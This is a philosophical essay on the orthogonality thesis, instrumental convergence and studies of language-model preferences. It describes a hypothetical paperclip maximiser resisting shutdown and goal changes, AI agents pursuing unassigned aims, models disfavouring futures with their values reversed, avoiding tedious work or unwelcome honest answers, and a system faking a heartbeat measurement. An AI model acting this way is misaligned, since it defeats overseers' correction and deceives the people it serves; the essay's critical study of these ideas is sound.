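Bostrom uses the paperclip maximiser to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version. By "intelligence" he means only effectiveness at achieving goals. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent could not function, for example because it needed twenty years each time it checked its goal. Anyone who denies that a highly intelligent system could have the final goal of making paperclips would have to say that a society with enormous resources could spend a million years trying to build one and would be bound to fail, which is very hard to believe. Armstrong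 also points out that great scientists have ranged from the humane Darwin to the vindictive Newton.

If the thesis is true, the complexity claim is false, at least about final goals. The paperclip maximiser would be extremely complex but have no interest in information for its own sake. The claim is that complex systems care about information by nature, so it fails if a complex system without that concern is possible, whether or not one exists.

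### Keeping things as a means

The defender might instead claim that every sufficiently intelligent system would preserve information because information is useful. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro have argued that a few intermediate goals would help with most final goals. For example, the maximiser would try to stay switched on because it could make no paperclips if switched off. It would also resist anyone who tried to change its goal to making staples, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

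Bostrom calls this second aim "goal-content integrity" and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself, so the maximiser could let one copy be destroyed if another with the same goal kept running.

So the maximiser would guard at least one piece of information, the description of its goal. It would keep many others, such as maps of iron deposits, but the maps would be useless once it had mined the iron. After turning everything else within reach into paperclips, it would, if it could, turn the computers it ran on into paperclips too, destroying the description of its goal.

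Someone who cares about a thing for its own sake, and not just as a means, will generally keep it after it stops being useful. A person who treasures a grandmother's letter does not throw it away after learning it by heart. A system whose final goal was to burn every archive on Earth would keep an accurate list of archives only until it had burned the last one, so keeping the list would not show that it cared about information for its own sake.

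### Humanity as a mine

The essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* tries to get something more reassuring out of instrumental goals. The argument goes like this:

1. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence could pursue it better if it were more intelligent.
2. Becoming more intelligent means finding better ways to compress what one observes, as when a neural network stores the patterns in a mass of data.
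3. Simulations are little help, because a system that already has the rules of a simulation learns nothing new about the world by running it.
4. So the system needs complexity that it has not simulated, which is scarce. Stars and gas planets are fairly simple, and life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest source anyone knows of.
5. So the system would preserve humanity and interfere with us as little as possible, to keep its data clean.

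The essay applies this even to the paperclip maximiser, which might meet a rival that turns everything into screwdrivers. Some pattern in human life might help the maximiser win, so it would be foolish to destroy us before learning all it could. The argument assumes that we do not threaten the system's survival, which would take priority over learning from us.

The third step is too strong, because knowing the rules is different from knowing what follows from them. Chess programs that started with only the rules have become stronger than any human by playing against themselves. The essay dismisses such self-play as useless for understanding the world, but an engineer who already knows the laws of physics can still use a simulation to learn that a bridge will fall down. Logical depth measures how long a short program takes to produce its output, and this can be extremely long, so a superintelligence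 might have plenty to discover without us.

One reader of the essay raised a more disturbing objection, asking why a society of free and happy humans would be the best way to arrange molecules to produce surprises. The reader suggested that a superintelligence might learn more from people toiling in "the creativity salt mines", from a genetically engineered species that did as it was told, or from a carefully designed chaotic machine. The author replied that interference would contaminate the data, much as training a language model on text written by other models makes it worse.

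That is a reason for some restraint, but scientists also learn a great deal by interfering on purpose in experiments. A superintelligence could leave one island of humans alone for comparison and do what it liked with the rest of us. The essay calls humanity "the Potosí mine of pure complexity", which is an unfortunate comparison because the Spanish forced many thousands of people to dig silver at Potosí, and large numbers of them died.

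Mines also run out, and so might what the maximiser can learn from us. Suppose the first year of studying us would help it make a thousand times as many paperclips as it could from our bodies and our planet, but each later year would be worth half as much as the one before. After eleven years, all the learning still to come would be worth slightly less than we were as raw material. The maximiser would then do better to use us than to preserve us for ever. The author could reply that people keep producing new things to learn. Perhaps we do, but by the essay's own theory, we would have less left to teach the system as it got better at compressing us.

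The essay cites the environmental movement, the sterilising of Mars probes, and the protection of the Nicobar islanders from outside contact as evidence that powerful beings come to value complexity. But many people who want to leave the islanders alone care about the islanders themselves. They are afraid of infecting them, or think they have a right to live as they choose. By contrast, a superintelligence that only wanted clean data would let children die of malaria if curing them would spoil its records.

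### Would it learn to be good?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a different reason for hope. He begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. Do staples count, or something 20 nanometres long, or something so flimsy it would snap at once? Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the system would have to learn what its goal was.

Learning a final goal is a puzzling idea, because learning requires a standard of correctness, and any such standard looks like the real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence. The system would adjust its aims and beliefs until they fitted together, treating none of them as fixed, much as people do when they try to work out what they really want.

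He then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows Street's character Hortense, who is indifferent to any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

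Software can split and copy itself, so it has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks the maximiser would see that its relation to its designers is like its descendants' relation to it. If it expects its descendants to carry on its goals, it should take its designers' goals seriously too. The designers wanted paperclips that could hold paper together, which are useless without paper and people. Since the designers' goals are also connected to those of other humans, the maximiser would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which he thinks is at least very close to ethical reasoning.

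The step from descendants back to designers is the weakest. A woman who knows that her parents had her so that somebody would run the family farm can become a dentist without being incoherent, and can still hope that her own children will take over her practice. Two things can also differ in important ways without a sharp line between them. Childhood passes gradually into adulthood, but there are still good reasons to let adults vote and not toddlers.

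Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He adds that if somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size, the system might have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". Even a system that had to learn might learn what its designers meant without adopting it as a goal.

If moral realism is true and turning people into paperclips is objectively wrong, a superintelligence might discover this, as it might prove a theorem. To conclude that it would then stop, we must also assume that anyone intelligent enough to recognise such a fact would be moved by it. Bostrom replies that an agent could be very good at finding means to its ends and still lack whatever sensitivity to objective reasons full rationality requires. Armstrong leaves the debate about realism aside, but remarks that we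 don't expect a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

Realism does affect what we can say about the maximiser. Parfit could call it mistaken, while Street could only defend our reasons for stopping it, as with her coherent Caligula. Neither response would protect us from it. Realism would support the complexity claim only if preserving information were objectively good.

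### Preferences without needs

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that first learn to predict the next word in billions of human texts. Developers then train them further, partly on people's judgements of their answers.

Heylighen, who traces the values of organisms to their need to keep themselves going, argues that today's language models have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". They produce answers for people and do nothing to maintain themselves. If the electricity fails, data centre staff have to restore it. He also argues that nothing a user types can upset a model. It might reply "that makes me feel anxious", but its network stays the same, and if someone deletes the conversation, no trace of the apparent upset remains.

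This last argument is weak. A man with severe amnesia may not remember this morning's toothache, but it still hurt. Heylighen has a stronger argument when he says that a model has nothing like a body at stake in the conversation. But if self-maintenance is not enough to show that sugar matters to a bacterium, we should be careful about assuming that nothing can matter to a system that doesn't maintain itself.

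Heylighen also rejects both of Bostrom's theses. He argues that language models learn facts and values from the same texts, so they do not learn one without the other. A model will complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong" or "evil", and it will not propose human flesh as a raw material when asked to design a paperclip factory.

A typical model may well answer that way, but the orthogonality thesis is about which systems are possible. The texts also include many thrillers, and a model that has learned from them can write in the voice of a poisoner as well as a doctor. Which values it displays depends on the prompt and its later training.

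Heylighen also argues that a single-minded maximiser could not cope with the real world. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, far too many to examine. Life offers many more options than chess, and nobody could list everything that might hinder paperclip production, from rust and termites to sunspots and nesting birds. He concludes that an intelligent agent needs many different values to judge what is relevant, and that one with a single overriding goal would be paralysed.

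Chess is a bad example for him, because a chess program pursues a single goal and beats every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences. It has learned which positions tend to lead to a win. A maximiser could similarly learn which situations tend to lead to more paperclips, and it would not need a complete list of obstacles to deal with the important ones. So an intelligent agent does need some sense of what is relevant, but that sense need not include our values.

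In some recent evaluations, AI agents have pursued aims that nobody had set for them. This is evidence against the idea that all their goals come from users, though some of these aims may have been means to an assigned task.

### Spivak on machines that might care

The mathematician David Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, agrees that present computers do not care but expects that people will invent some that do. He points out that "computers" were once people who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing worked out the mechanical steps of their work, such as reading a symbol, erasing it and turning the page, but left out why they did it. Some cared about the mission, others about their families or mathematics.

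Spivak admits that he has no theory of care, but he gives a provisional account. To care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to stay faithful to that possibility beyond any particular goal or measurement. If a computer in charge of a patient were told that success means detecting a heartbeat, it might install a machine that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A nurse who cared would see that the measurement no longer reflected the patient's condition and rush to the bedside.

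This is more demanding than both uses of "care" in the earlier cases. By this account, a paperclip maximiser that never evaluates whether its goal is still worth pursuing would not care about anything, even though its goals, in the terms of the care light cone, could cover the whole reachable universe.

Spivak imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. Besides monitoring them accurately, the AI would have to be bothered by their decay, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. The agents that shared each other's hunger would have failed this test, because cutting the connection would also have relieved them. Spivak says he doesn't know how to specify the missing part, and he suspects that this is the real difficulty. He thinks evolution managed it because organisms that could easily override such signals did not survive.

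His evidence that current models lack care is mostly his own experience. They do poor work unless he supervises them, and they never return to an unfinished project unless he calls them. But AI agents already finish many long tasks unsupervised, and a programmer could easily make one return to a project every morning. Neither behaviour would show that an agent cared, so its absence is weak evidence that a model doesn't. The heartbeat case is a better test because it concerns what a system does when its instructions conflict with the patient's good.

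### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. One question was whether they would rather save a child from a terminal illness or save OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up its trained networks, from permanent deletion. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

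They then looked for a scale of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each spread is 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

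The larger the model, the better such scales fitted its answers. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. If they had answered at random but stuck to each answer, the figure would have been 25%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

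Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. This looks like Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that the models actively resist change. People generally dislike the idea of someone rewriting their values, and the models may have learned to answer as people would.

Coherence alone shows very little about whether a system wants anything. A program that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never contradict itself, but it would want nothing. Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply to this. They translated the questions into six other languages for two of the models and got very similar rankings, so the models were evidently responding to what the words meant.

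When some models had no firm preference, they nearly always picked "A", or nearly always "B", whatever the options were. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when forced to choose, and found that averaging answers over both orders of the options made the utilities fit better. The study's most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o's answers implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics found that rewording the question made the model's preferences between nationalities much weaker, and one of the researchers has said that letting models reason before answering brings such exchange rates much closer to one-to-one.

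*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applied a tougher test of coherence. The researchers took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Suppose a model would rather protect a small forest than fund a museum. If it also thinks a large forest is better than a small one, it should choose the large forest over the museum too. The researchers compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which the model chose each version at least as often as the less desirable ones.

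| Model | Fully ordered, without reasoning | Fully ordered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average across all 16 model variants tested was 59.5%. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent, and letting a model reason first helped more than making it larger. The models could identify the better of two versions when comparing them directly, agreeing with the intended order about 97% of the time. The test is strict, because a single small reversal among seven versions counts as failure, and the choices mostly moved in the right direction. But the results undermine the idea that making a model larger is enough to give it stable values.

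### Choices that have consequences

All these questions were hypothetical, and people may not do what they say they would. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that preferences inferred from these choices described later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

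Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. A utility scale built from some of the models' choices predicted about 94% of the others. The researchers then used the preferred outcomes as incentives for better work, but this had no reliable effect. If a man ranked famine relief far above everything else but worked no harder when his work would relieve a famine, we would doubt that he cared much about it.

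In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing crossword clues. Models generally chose the shorter option more often for tedious tasks, even when the tedious and creative tasks needed answers of the same length. More capable models tended to show a larger difference.

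In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven, based on an estimated effect of 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The models most liked questions that led to the kind of thing they wrote when told to write whatever they wanted, usually a contemplative essay on a subject such as memory or silence.

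More capable models also contradicted themselves less often when choosing questions, though this trend weakened when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, similarly found that models can rank economic options sensibly even though irrelevant features of the menu affect their choices.

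Wang and colleagues think developers did not deliberately train many of these preferences, since a company that sells help with dull work would hardly want its product to avoid such work. That makes the preferences more interesting than a programmed rule. But people complain about dull work in many of the texts that models learn from, so a model might avoid it by imitating them.

### What behaviour can show about caring

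If caring requires only a disposition to promote something, behaviour can be good evidence of it. We should check whether a system pursues the same outcome when we change the wording, gives up other things for it, and corrects a faulty measurement of it. Language models meet some of these conditions for some outcomes. Their dislike of tedious tasks is better evidence of caring than their stated views about world poverty, because it affects what they do.

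It is much harder to tell whether anything affects language models in the way that hunger affects a cat. A cat's cries are evidence of hunger partly because cats resemble us and partly because they did not learn to cry from descriptions of hunger. A language model was trained on many descriptions of boredom and distress, so it could produce the right words and choices whether or not it felt anything. This doesn't prove that it feels nothing. Wang and colleagues take no position on the question.

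A system's account of itself may not help much either. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, describe a program that starts with no notion of a goal. It observes its own actions, works out what it seems to be trying to achieve, and then judges events by whether they help. They call its concerns "cold", meaning that it has information about what matters to its goals but no feelings about it. They also accept that a system could see itself as having goals that do not determine its behaviour. A machine that said it cared might therefore be describing a feeling or a cold concern, or be wrong about itself.

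None of these experiments shows that models care about preserving information for its own sake. To test that, we could offer a model a choice between keeping a record that would never be useful to anyone and getting something it usually prefers. If it kept the record every time, we would have found a disposition that the paperclip maximiser lacks. But the model might have learned this disposition from archivists' writing, and one such model would not show that complex systems have it by nature.

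Suppose instead that somebody built a maximiser that really cared about paperclips and was miserable whenever it ran out of wire. Like the passer-by who meets the drugged Sisyphus, we would have a reason to spare it misery if we safely could, but its love of paperclips would give us no reason to want more of them.
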